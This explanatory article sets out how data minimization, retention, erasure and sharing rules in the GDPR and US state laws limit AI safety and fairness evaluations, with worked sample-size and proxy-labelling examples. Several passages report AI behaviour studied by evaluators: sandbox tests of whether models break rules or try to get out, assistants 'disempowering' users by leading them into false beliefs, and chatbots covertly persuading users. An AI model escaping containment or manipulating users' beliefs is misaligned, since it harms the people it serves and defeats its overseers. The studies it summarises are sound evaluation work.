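# How data deletion and minimization rules limit AI safety evaluations

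## What deletion and minimization rules require

Privacy law limits how much personal data an organisation may gather, what it may do with the data and how long it may keep it. The European Union sets these limits in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The United States has no general federal counterpart, so states have written their own laws. AI safety evaluations test whether an AI system causes or could cause harm, for example by treating some groups of people worse than others or by repeating private details from its training text. Many of these tests need no personal data, but others need records that privacy law bars organisations from holding.

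An online rental platform that uses a model to rank people applying for homes might be unable to tell a regulator whether the model treats ethnic groups equally. The platform has every application and ranking, but it cannot compare how the groups fared because it never recorded anyone's ethnicity, which it did not need to know to let a flat. AI auditors writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describe this as a familiar start to an audit, with the client's data scientists and lawyers at a standstill over how to test the model. Some of their clients had cut their data so far that they could not check whether the model was accurate, let alone fair.

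The platform has complied with the rules, including data minimization, which requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what a stated purpose needs. Evaluators also face limits on reusing data, keeping it, holding it after a person asks for its deletion, and sharing it. Each limit restricts something different, so a plan that avoids one can still conflict with another.

### Which data the rules cover

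All of these limits apply to personal data, which is data about an identifiable person. Records in which codes replace names are pseudonymised data, and the law still covers them because someone with extra information can link them to a person. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) cites a well-known failure from 2006, when the internet company AOL released search logs under user numbers and New York Times reporters identified user 4417749. Anonymised data, which nobody can reasonably link to a person any longer, falls outside data protection law. That makes it attractive to evaluators, but Biega and Finck warn that perfect anonymisation is often infeasible.

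EU law protects special category data most strictly. Article 9 of the GDPR defines this as data about a person's race or ethnicity, health, sex life, sexual orientation, politics, religion, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify them. American state laws protect a similar but not identical set, which they call "sensitive data". Anyone testing for discrimination will usually want some of this data.

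The EU is revising the GDPR, but the changes are not yet law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think-tank report with support from Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among others, describes the proposed definition as "relative", meaning that the same record could be personal data for one organisation and not for another. Under that definition, an outside auditor who held coded records without the key might have escaped the rules. The member states agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament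 had not settled its own position when White wrote, and on 17 November the German news site netzpolitik.org still listed the changes as planned on its topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

### Do not collect

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. If an organisation could get the same result with less personal data, or with anonymous data, it will struggle to defend using more. Article 9 bans processing special category data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. There are also exceptions for research and bias testing, with conditions attached.

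Regulations from California's privacy agency (CPPA, 2026) let a business collect, use, keep and share personal information only as far as is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a purpose that consumers would reasonably expect, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Whether a business meets this standard depends on the minimum information the purpose needs, the possible harm to consumers and any safeguards against that harm. The agency suggests automatic deletion within a set time as one safeguard. A company can therefore strengthen its case for asking about ethnicity by promising to delete the answers soon, but it then has to finish its test before the deletion date.

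Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act goes further. It took effect on 1 October 2025 and became enforceable in April 2026 (Manohar and Grimm, 2025, *What You Need to Know About Maryland's New Data Privacy Law*). The codified text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, limits ordinary collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide "a specific product or service requested by the consumer". Collection of sensitive data must be "strictly necessary" to that product or service. Someone applying for a flat has not requested a fairness audit. Asking applicants for consent may not help either, because the codified clause offers no consent alternative. The Act makes an exception to its ban on discriminatory processing for a company's self-testing against discrimination, but that exception does not on its face relax the "strictly necessary" test. The rental platform would have to find an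 applicable provision among the Act's other exemptions.

A company might try to avoid the problem by using proxy labels, which are guesses at people's group membership made from other data such as surname and address. Delaware is about to make this harder. From 1 January 2027, the state will apply stronger minimization standards to sensitive data and will count as sensitive any inference that a company uses to reveal a sensitive characteristic, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026). A guessed ethnicity would very likely count as such an inference.

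### Do not reuse

Often the data needed for a safety evaluation already exists, but the company collected it for another purpose. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must name a "specified, explicit and legitimate" purpose before it collects data, and later uses must be compatible with that purpose.

Biega and Finck think that, of the two parts, compatibility constrains companies much more than naming a purpose does. Almost any lawful purpose will pass if the company words it precisely enough. European regulators have rejected "improving user experience" as too vague, but Biega and Finck expect that "provide personalized video recommendations" would be specific enough. Under guidance that European regulators issued in 2013, compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are related, what people expected when they handed over the data, how sensitive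 the data is and what safeguards the company adds. If the new use is incompatible, the company cannot simply cite another legal ground for processing. It has to anonymise the data, obtain consent, or find a specific permission in law, such as the one for scientific research.

A company that writes "measuring whether our ranking model rejects ethnic groups at different rates" into its stated purposes before collecting data is in a far better position to run that test than one that thinks of it two years later. Stating the purpose only as "AI safety" would probably be too vague.

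California's compatibility test supports the same conclusion. The CPPA sees a strong link between providing a service and using customers' data to fix errors in it, but a weak link between storing someone's files in the cloud and using them to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. Testing the product a customer uses resembles the first example, while using that customer's records to test a different model is closer to the second.

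### Delete on schedule

The storage limitation rule in Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR lets an organisation keep identifiable data only as long as the data's purpose requires. Organisations usually apply this rule by setting a retention window, the time between the recording of data and its scheduled deletion. In 2020, Google made automatic deletion of web activity the default for new users, with windows of 3 to 18 months. Regulators punish companies that have no effective limit. Biega and Finck mention a Spanish bank that was fined for still processing a customer's data sixteen years after the business relationship ended.

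Evaluators can't study changes that take longer than the data's retention window. Suppose a chatbot company deletes conversations after 30 days. An evaluator who wants to know whether some users grew more distressed over six months of use can see only one month of conversations at any time. When a new kind of harm comes to light, the evaluator also can't check whether it was already present in last year's conversations. How long AI companies should keep conversations became an open dispute in 2026.

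### Delete on request

An erasure request is a person's legal demand that an organisation delete the data it holds about them. Article 17 of the GDPR grants this right on several grounds, including that the data is no longer needed for its original purpose or that the person has withdrawn consent. Maryland's Act, as passed by the Maryland General Assembly (2024), gives consumers a right to delete both data they provided and data the company obtained elsewhere, unless another law requires the company to keep it. The company has 45 days to respond and may take another 45 if the request is complex.

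Erasure requests remove only scattered records, unlike a scheduled purge, but they can still skew a test set because the people who make them are unlikely to be a random sample of users. Someone whom a chatbot has hurt or embarrassed has more reason than most to want the conversation deleted. A test set that loses one record in a hundred this way could lose a much larger share of the cases the evaluator was looking for.

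A company can delete a document from its training data, but a model already trained on that document may still reflect it. CERRE calls this a structural mismatch, because the right to erasure assumes that an organisation can find a piece of data and reverse what it did with it, whereas a trained model spreads what it has learned across its parameters. According to Biega and Finck, complete removal often means retraining the model from scratch on the remaining data, at considerable cost. The company can therefore lose the text it would need to check which traces of it remain in the model.

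### Do not share

A company that may lawfully hold records may still be unable to share them, because disclosure is a use of the data and has to meet the same tests. The Belgian regulator found that a school breached the GDPR by emailing parents with every address visible, which the message did not require. In California, the CPPA reasons that shoppers expect a retailer to give their address to a delivery firm, since the firm's role is obvious, but may not expect disclosure to a company whose role they cannot see. Disclosure to an outside evaluator may be similarly unexpected, since few customers know the evaluator exists.

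Maryland applies its "strictly necessary" test to both collecting and sharing sensitive data, and bans selling it outright. Delaware will soon require companies to carry out due diligence on third parties that receive personal data and to sign contracts with them on specific terms. These rules make independent testing harder, though a company can still test its own model on data it may lawfully use for that purpose. A regulator or the public may have good reason to trust the company's own result less than an independent one.

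### Limits that come from contracts

Some limits come from promises companies make to customers. The strictest is zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement that an AI provider will not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. A hospital or law firm might insist on it before letting staff use a model. The provider can still run its own tests on the model, but it cannot later examine what that customer's staff asked or how the model responded.

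Privacy statutes also require deletion terms in contracts. In Maryland, a company that hires another firm to process personal data must have a contract that states how long the processing will last. The contract must also require the hired firm to delete or return all the data at the end of the service if the company tells it to, unless a law requires the firm to keep the data. An evaluation firm hired on these terms may have to give up its evidence when the job ends, leaving it unable to rerun the analysis if someone disputes the result.

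Legal exceptions to deletion rules do not override a provider's contracts. If a statute permits but does not require a provider to keep data for safety testing, a provider that has promised a customer to keep nothing is still bound by that promise.

### Why the rules exist

The oldest argument for minimization is that data cannot leak from an organisation that never held it or has already deleted it. The AOL case shows why removing names is a poor substitute. Records can also cause harm through what people infer from them. Biega and Finck point to research that inferred political convictions, sexual preferences and personality traits from ordinary data such as social media activity and film ratings.

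The other long-standing worry is that personal data will be repurposed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group in Washington, gave the Maryland Senate the example of Pray.com, a religious social networking app (EPIC, 2024). BuzzFeed had reported in 2022 that the app collected a great deal of information about its users, including the wording of their posts, and combined it with data from elsewhere. Users presumably thought they were writing those posts to fellow believers.

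Repurposing data can do serious damage when the data identifies members of a vulnerable group. In August 2026 privacy advocates alleged that data brokers were breaking Maryland's data privacy law by selling data to police and federal immigration agencies, as Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*. That month civil rights and privacy organisations filed a complaint against seven companies, according to CBS News' *Coalition alleges companies are violating Maryland's new data privacy law* (2026). These allegations bear directly on the rental platform, because a table that lets an auditor compare ethnic groups also lists each person's group and address. If that table were misused, the people the fairness test is meant to protect would be most at risk.

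### Does minimization always mean less data?

On the strict reading, less data is always better, and anyone who wants more has to justify it. Privacy advocates come close to this view. EPIC told the Maryland senators that modern tracking is too complex and opaque for most internet users to understand or control. If so, a notice and an "I agree" button protect nobody, and the law has to limit what companies collect. In September 2026 EPIC praised Delaware's new law for "strictly protecting" sensitive data. The law bars companies from selling such data unless the sale is strictly necessary for something the consumer requested, and the advertising industry opposed it, according to MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026). In Europe, *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, accused the member states of creating "massive loopholes for AI" with their October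 position on the GDPR.

The contextual reading starts from the word "adequate". Too little data can be inadequate, and Biega and Finck conclude that adequacy may sometimes require an organisation to process more, for instance when a model performs badly for groups underrepresented in its training data. They also point out that Article 5 requires fairness and accuracy alongside minimization, without ranking them. An organisation therefore cannot fully answer a charge of unfairness by citing minimization, or use fairness to justify collecting any data it likes.

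The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025) makes a broader version of this argument. The centre is part of the law firm Hunton and is funded by the firm and more than 85 member companies. It argues that minimization sets no particular volume but requires each item of personal data to serve a purpose, so a very large dataset may be lawful and a single item may be excessive. In support, it can cite the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein, which have taken the position that processing large datasets to reduce biased outcomes does not violate minimization. But the centre also wants flexible retention periods and room for "socially beneficial" reuse, which go further than the adequacy argument supports. Needing ethnicity labels on a test set does not justify keeping everyone's records in case they prove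 useful. Britain's regulator, whose guidance the centre summarises, rejects processing data on that basis.

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) found some support for each side in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*. They deleted as many entries as possible from a dataset, choosing which to delete separately for each person, while keeping the drop in the trained model's accuracy within a set limit. With a bank's marketing data, they could keep just 18.75 per cent of the entries if they accepted a 2 per cent drop in accuracy, and 6.25 per cent if they accepted a 5 per cent drop. Most of the data was superfluous, as the strict reading would predict. They then attacked the trimmed datasets, using correlations between the remaining entries to reconstruct missing values and outside data to re-identify people. Deleting entries did not reliably protect people's privacy against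 either attack.

The experiment also shows that which data is necessary depends heavily on the purpose. The algorithms kept whatever data helped accuracy. An algorithm with that goal could discard the ethnicity column if it added nothing to the model's accuracy, even though a fairness test needs it. If the purpose also included equal treatment, the column would be necessary.

In practice, the answer depends on who defines the purpose, and the laws differ on this more than the two camps' slogans suggest. Under the GDPR the organisation defines it, within limits, so the contextual reading is persuasive there, although Article 9 still requires a separate exception before the rental platform may record anyone's ethnicity. In California, the consumer's reasonable expectations limit which purposes the organisation can choose. Maryland ties the purpose to the product the consumer requested, and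 its rule for sensitive data has no word like "adequate" that could support an argument for collecting more.

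## Working out what personal data an evaluation needs

Because necessity depends on purpose, an evaluator has to settle what a test will measure before anyone can judge which records it needs. France's data protection regulator recommends this order to people building AI systems. CNIL's *Taking into account data protection when designing the system* (2024) starts with the system's objective, then turns to the method and the strictly necessary data, and ends with a check such as a pilot study. CIPL, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, likewise wants organisations to define the purpose and consider less intrusive alternatives before they justify the volume of data. Much the same order suits an evaluator:

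1. State the quantity the test will measure.
2. List the fields, the links between records and the length of time it requires.
3. Match each requirement to the limit that blocks it.
4. Look for the least intrusive design that still measures the same quantity.

### Applying the procedure

The rental platform could measure its ranking model's fairness in several ways, each needing different data. It could compare the model's rejection rates across ethnic groups over the past six months. It could also limit that comparison to applicants who can afford the rent, but then it would need every applicant's income too. Or it could measure how the model's ranking changes when an invented applicant gets a different name, which requires no data about real applicants.

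Links between records are easy to overlook because they are not columns in a database. The platform might hold every ranking and a survey of its applicants' ethnicity but still be unable to compare groups because nothing joins the survey answers to the rankings. The requirements and limits for the six-month rejection gap match up as follows.

| What the test requires | Limit that could block it |
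|---|---|
| Each applicant's ethnicity | Collection: the GDPR requires an Article 9 exception, and Maryland requires strict necessity to the service |
| Rankings the platform produced in order to let flats | Reuse: testing must be a stated purpose or a compatible one |
| A code joining each ethnicity answer to a ranking | The joined records are pseudonymised data, so all the limits still apply |
| Six months of decisions | Storage: a shorter retention window removes the early months, and erasure requests leave gaps |
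| Access for an outside auditor | Sharing: disclosure must meet the same tests, and a contract may forbid it |

The evaluator can then redesign the part of the evaluation that causes the problem. CNIL tells developers to prefer a technique that needs less personal data if it achieves the same result. Testing with invented applicants needs less personal data, but it does not achieve the same result. It shows how the model responds to a name, while real applicants from two groups may also differ in income, address and rental history. The test is still worth running, but it does not measure the gap in rejection rates between the real groups.

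Other changes do not affect the quantity being measured. The platform could use broad ethnic categories, draw a random sample of applicants, or calculate the rejection totals itself and give the auditor only those. It can also remove columns after running the model, which does not change the measured gap. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending in Georgia and the other predicting public health insurance coverage in New York. When auditors had to run the insurance model on data that already had columns missing, the results became unreliable after the loss of just two or three of the least important columns.

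A dry run can catch mistakes before anyone collects real data. CNIL's *Development of AI Systems* (2026), a checklist for developers, recommends doing this with fictitious, synthetic or anonymised data. A few hundred invented applications would be enough to show that the platform's survey isn't linked to its rankings.

### Evaluations that need only the model

Many AI safety evaluations use no personal data, so they never reach the third step. Capability benchmarks score a model on mathematics problems, programming tasks or exam questions. Behaviour tests run the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and record whether it breaks rules or tries to get out.

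Some questions about harm to users also fit this design. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI assistants "disempower" people by leading them into false beliefs, value judgments that are not their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Part of the study tested preference models, which score an assistant's answers during training. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidate conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. Even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

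Data minimization barely affects work like this. A team can keep its prompts and outputs for years, share them with other laboratories and rerun the prompts on every new model. The work involves personal data only if someone copies prompts from real users or the model produces details about a real person. An evaluator who can test a concern by checking how the model responds to a given input should therefore try that first. Such a test will not measure how often the problem arises in practice, though. Sharma and colleagues, for example, caution that their 360 prompts do not represent realistic use.

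### Evaluations with recruited participants

Evaluators usually need human participants to measure how a model changes people, and they can recruit them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot platform and let registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. These stealthy arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation.

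That small effect would have been hard to interpret without the chat logs, which showed that 40 per cent of the targeted users never came across the subject. Velez and colleagues could therefore estimate the effect on those who heard an argument by dividing the average shift in opinion by the share of people the experiment had exposed to one. The result was 0.068 standard deviations, still far below the effect of the open conversation.

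Both numbers in that division are group averages, so the calculation does not in principle require matching a person's chats to their survey answers, though it does require knowing who finished the study. Another of their analyses did require that match, because they looked separately at people whose chats had included an opportunity to bring up the subject within 24 hours of the final survey. An evaluator who wanted only the first result could do without this more intrusive link.

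Companies can also combine recruitment with their own records. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied 981 people for 28 days, working with OpenAI, which gave the researchers access to conversation data. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

Consent removes much of the legal difficulty, since participants can agree in advance to the data collection, its purpose and the storage period. But paid volunteers are not ordinary users. Velez and colleagues paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, and the participants knew they were in a study. Participants also drop out. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI completed the first survey, but only 439 of them completed the second, about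 a year later. The researchers had to correct for possible differences between those who left and those who stayed.

### Evaluations that analyse live data and discard it

When an evaluation needs data from ordinary use, the evaluator can sometimes analyse the data as it arrives, keep the totals and discard the records. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes such a system for Recorder, a transcription app on Google's Pixel phones. If users have agreed to help improve the app, their phones encrypt some transcripts and send them to a sealed area of a processor that Google's staff cannot look into. A small language model there sorts the transcripts by topic. Google receives only totals, with enough random noise added that no single user's data can noticeably change them. The system can also have a model rate the accuracy of the app's summaries.

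Google plans a related system for Android's safety classifiers, which detect unwanted content on the phone itself. The system would measure how well these classifiers catch threats while the content stays on the phone (Gascón and Raykova, 2026, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*). It would add a layer of cryptography because researchers regularly discover ways to leak data from sealed hardware.

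With either system, nobody can examine an individual case. If the accuracy rating for Recorder's summaries suddenly fell, the developers could not read the failed summaries to find out why. They could only run another query and get another aggregate result.

### Evaluations that need stored records

Evaluators can answer some questions only by examining past conversations. In their main analysis, Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of them, or about one in 1,300.

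Privacy restrictions limited a study of disempowerment in Anthropic's user conversations to single transcripts, so the researchers defined disempowerment as something that happens within one situation. They could not follow users into later conversations to see whether they had acted on the advice. The researchers also looked for a trend over the preceding year, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period. They therefore used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which the company keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise reflected a change in the kind of user who leaves ratings.

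### How many people a test needs

The necessity argument also has to cover the number of people whose data the evaluation uses. In its guidance for developers, CNIL accepts a statistical analysis of the minimum amount of data needed as a justification for the volume, so an evaluator should do this analysis before collecting anything.

Suppose the rental platform's model rejects 20 per cent of one group and 22 per cent of another. The evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap (80 per cent power) and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no gap (the 5 per cent level). *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, gives a formula for the smallest gap that a sample can detect. Rearranged, it gives the number of people needed in each group:

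n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

The values z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 are the standard ones for the 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power. The average rejection rate, p, is 0.21, and the gap, d, is 0.02:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,500

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample, because the formula divides by the gap squared.

The smaller group is harder to fill. If it makes up 5 per cent of users, and 10 per cent of users disclose their group when asked, only one request in 200 identifies a member of the smaller group. To identify 6,500 members, the platform must ask 6,500 ÷ (0.05 × 0.10) = 1.3 million users.

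The evaluator can reduce that number by using all the larger group's answers. If everyone else belongs to the larger group, the same survey would bring in about 124,000 answers from it, far more than the 6,500 the formula requires. Using the extra answers, the evaluator would need only about 3,500 from the smaller group and could ask about 700,000 users. Detecting a gap of two percentage points would still mean asking a great many people about their ethnicity.

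Real datasets often include far fewer people than a test needs. The audit in *KAISEN* required roughly 8,000 patients per group, but the median subgroup had 308 and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), another study of clinical AI, only 57 of 156 subgroups were large enough. A small sample can even make a model seem biased against the wrong group. In one simulation by Zaccour and colleagues, the model disadvantaged Black defendants by seven percentage points, but in a quarter of the samples of 500 people it appeared to disadvantage white defendants.

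*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends that when a subgroup is too small to test, evaluators treat it as unresolved rather than as showing no disparity. They can then collect more data, pool related groups or examine the decision process, including which features the model uses.

A larger sample does not help if the people who disclose their group differ from those who don't. Group labels can be missing because organisations never collected them, people declined to give them, or records are inconsistent. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, notes that labels are sometimes missing more often for some groups than for others.

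Suppose the platform's model rejects 20 per cent of applicants in both groups. In the larger group, accepted and rejected applicants are equally likely to disclose their ethnicity. In the smaller group, 11.3 per cent of rejected applicants disclose it but only 10 per cent of accepted applicants do, perhaps because the rejected ones suspect discrimination. Rejected applicants will then make up 22 per cent of the smaller group's answers, and the evaluator will find a two-point gap in rejection rates that does not exist. Asking ten times as many people would only make the false result look more certain. The platform could avoid this particular bias by asking before applicants learn the outcome. It could also use proxy labels instead of asking, but they introduce errors of their own.

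### Common planning errors

A team that deletes its records as soon as it has a result cannot check that result. Tomar simulated audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. When he repeated an audit with complete group labels but a different random seed, which also changed the sample of records, the recommendation changed in 53.8 per cent of comparisons. An organisation that had deleted everything after the first run could not have found this out. CNIL advises developers to set a separate retention period for each phase of a project. An evaluator can set one period for the analysis and a longer one for checks and disputes.

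Another error is to keep only totals that are too coarse to break down further. Totals can be enough for the question they were designed to answer. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a fraud detection algorithm for childcare benefits using only tables of its past decisions by gender. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the analysis was used as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But tables by gender cannot be used to study ethnicity later, and separate tables for gender and ethnicity do not show how women in one ethnic group fared. The evaluator has to choose which characteristics to combine before the records are deleted, while remembering that a total covering only two or three people may identify them.

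Evaluators can also give up too soon, calling a test impossible when the rules have blocked only their first design. In 2023 the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net wanted to audit the family allowance fund's fraud detection algorithm. It had no dataset of real claimants with known outcomes and could not query the model, so it built a replica from what it knew of the algorithm and tested it on invented profiles of typical claimants. This let the group examine how the algorithm treated different kinds of claimant, though not how often the fund had wrongly flagged real families. If the rules block every design that measures the intended quantity, evaluators can still measure a related one, as long as they state in the published result which quantity they measured.

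## Measuring demographic disparities when group membership is unrecorded

The rental platform's data doesn't include ethnicity, so an evaluator who wants to know how its model treats ethnic groups has to ask applicants for their group, infer it from their names and addresses, or use a method that doesn't require it. The evaluator can run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in a name or stated identity, or estimate only bounds on the size of the gap between groups. These methods do not all measure the same quantity.

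| Method | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people | The gap in real outcomes among those who answer | Answers linked to outcomes |
| Inferring membership | The gap in real outcomes between people with different proxy labels | Names, addresses and outcomes |
| Paired prompts | How the model's response changes with a signal of identity | Access to the model |
| Bounds | A range that contains the real gap if certain assumptions hold | Inferred probabilities, outcomes and a way to check the assumptions |

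### Why companies lack the data

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations who worked on algorithmic fairness or on company policies that affected it. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Nearly every company that collected its own data knew its users' age and gender, but few knew their race, except in hiring, healthcare and some financial services. Most therefore never tested for racial bias. A product manager in social media said people asked "Where's race?" at every assessment.

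The pattern follows the law, since the GDPR treats race as special category data but not age or gender. Few interviewees thought the GDPR ruled out collecting data on race, but their companies generally preferred to avoid the risk, even though most of the interviewees worked in the United States. Requests for new data needed approval from legal and policy teams, who asked whether the measurement was worth the privacy concerns, and many requests stalled there. Companies were also wary of inferring race. One legal or policy specialist pointed out that customers who exercise their right to see their data might discover that the company had been guessing at their identity.

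Public datasets also lack some demographic information. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 36 datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. None recorded religion. Three recorded disability, but no experiment in the survey used that information. Race labels are a poor substitute for religion, partly because official American statistics have long counted people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as white. A comparison by race could therefore fail to show that a model treats Muslims badly.

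### Asking people

Asking people which group they belong to comes closest to measuring the actual disparity, though small groups and selective disclosure can still mislead the evaluator. The answers record how people identify themselves, which may differ from how others see them. A landlord who discriminates by surname, for example, may not know how the applicant identifies. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, mentions an argument that inferred labels may sometimes suit a test of bias based on perceived race better than self-reports do.

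Usually only some people answer. Tomar tested the effect in his simulated audits of American census data by hiding between 20 and 100 per cent of the group labels, sometimes at random and sometimes mostly from minorities. The audit's recommended method for making the model fairer changed in 37.3 per cent of comparisons, less than the 53.8 per cent he had found when he reran the audit with complete labels.

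With no labels at all, the recommendation changed 60.2 per cent of the time, but much of this came from how ties were broken. Two of the methods need group labels to have any effect, so without them they produced the same model as making no correction, and an alphabetical tie-break chose among the identical models. When Tomar counted those as one, the figure fell to 43.7 per cent.

These results do not show that an evaluator can measure a gap without labels, because Tomar hid the labels only from the methods that adjust the model and always measured the disparities with a complete set. His simulations test whether an organisation can still choose a remedy when its labels are incomplete, assuming somebody can evaluate the result properly.

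He proposes that every audit report disclose nine items, including the number of people whose group is unknown, whether some groups lose labels more often than others, and how often the result changes on a rerun. He also wants reports to give the worst-off group's accuracy beside overall accuracy, because a gap between groups can shrink when a model simply gets worse. In his simulations, setting a different decision threshold for each group narrowed the gap in error rates by 8.7 percentage points but cut overall accuracy by 13.3 points.

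New York City's Local Law 144 requires published bias audits of automated hiring tools to compare outcomes by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, and to give the number of people whose category is unknown. But the city's rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, so a small minority can be missing from the published results even if its members disclosed their ethnicity.

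### Inferring membership from surnames and addresses

The best-known way to infer race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines what a surname suggests about someone's race with what their address suggests, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In the notation of Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r is:

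P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

The sum in the denominator runs over all the groups. Suppose there are only two, A and B, and the platform wants to label one applicant:

1. Look up the surname in census tables. Say 40 per cent of the people who have it belong to group A and 60 per cent to group B.
2. Look up the area. Say 3 in every 10,000 members of group A live there, and 1 in every 10,000 members of group B.
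3. Multiply the two figures for each group. Group A gets 0.4 × 0.0003 = 0.00012, and group B gets 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006.
4. Divide each result by their total, 0.00018. The applicant has a 67 per cent chance of belonging to group A and a 33 per cent chance of belonging to group B.

The surname alone pointed to group B, but the address outweighed it. Multiplying the figures is valid only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same group. Relatives who share a surname and live near each other break this assumption. A common variant, BIFSG, also multiplies by a figure for the first name and makes the same assumption about it.

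The evaluator can work with the probabilities directly or give each person the label of the most likely group. Xin and colleagues assigned labels to 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the electoral roll records the race that voters report. Of the voters whom BIFSG labelled Black, 73.9 per cent had described themselves as Black, and of those it labelled white, 86.1 per cent had described themselves as white. But the method also labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters white, which is nearly a third.

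### How labelling errors distort a gap

Suppose the rental platform's model shortlists 20 per cent of applicants from group A and 30 per cent from group B. The proxy labels are right for 80 per cent of the people labelled A and 90 per cent of those labelled B. The evaluator sees only the labels, so each observed rate is a mixture:

- Labelled A: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 22%
- Labelled B: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 20% = 29%

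A true gap of ten percentage points now looks like seven. In general, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the sum of the two accuracy rates minus one, which here is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. An evaluator who knew both rates could divide 7 by 0.7 to recover the true gap.

The calculation assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to outcomes within each group, meaning that the model shortlists members of group A at the same rate whether or not the proxy labels them correctly, and likewise for group B. This assumption is doubtful if the model favours applicants from certain neighbourhoods, because the proxy also uses addresses. For example, if the model favours mostly group B areas, a member of group A who lives in one is more likely both to be mislabelled and to be shortlisted.

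The following table shows both cases for 1,000 people with each label. The true rates stay at 20 and 30 per cent throughout.

| Label and true group | People | Shortlisted, if errors are unrelated to outcomes | Shortlisted, if errors follow neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A, truly A | 800 | 160 | 144 |
| Labelled A, truly B | 200 | 60 | 36 |
| Labelled B, truly B | 900 | 270 | 294 |
| Labelled B, truly A | 100 | 20 | 36 |
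| **Observed rate, label A** | 1,000 | 22% | 18% |
| **Observed rate, label B** | 1,000 | 29% | 33% |

When labelling errors depend on neighbourhood, the bias reverses and the ten-point gap appears to be fifteen points. Dividing by 0.7 would then increase the error, giving a gap of about 21 points. The labels are equally accurate in both cases, so an evaluator cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a proxy overstates or understates a disparity.

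### Proxy errors in insurance and lending

Xin and colleagues found both kinds of bias in real data. They took voters in the 100 North Carolina ZIP codes with the most voters and assigned each one the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age, gender and ZIP code. They then estimated how much more each racial group paid than white voters, first with self-reported race and then with proxy labels.

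With self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mixing the groups through labelling errors would by itself have shrunk that gap to $1.71, but the proxy labels raised the estimate to $3.42. For Hispanic voters, they lowered the estimate from $3.55 to $3.32. The proxy estimate for Black voters was still too high after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment.

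The bias arose because labelling errors were more common in ZIP codes whose racial make-up differed sharply from the state's, and premiums in those ZIP codes differed too. The study's design probably made this worse, since its premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and gender, and the proxy also relied on ZIP code data. An insurer's real prices depend on driving records and many other factors, so the bias there could be smaller or in the opposite direction.

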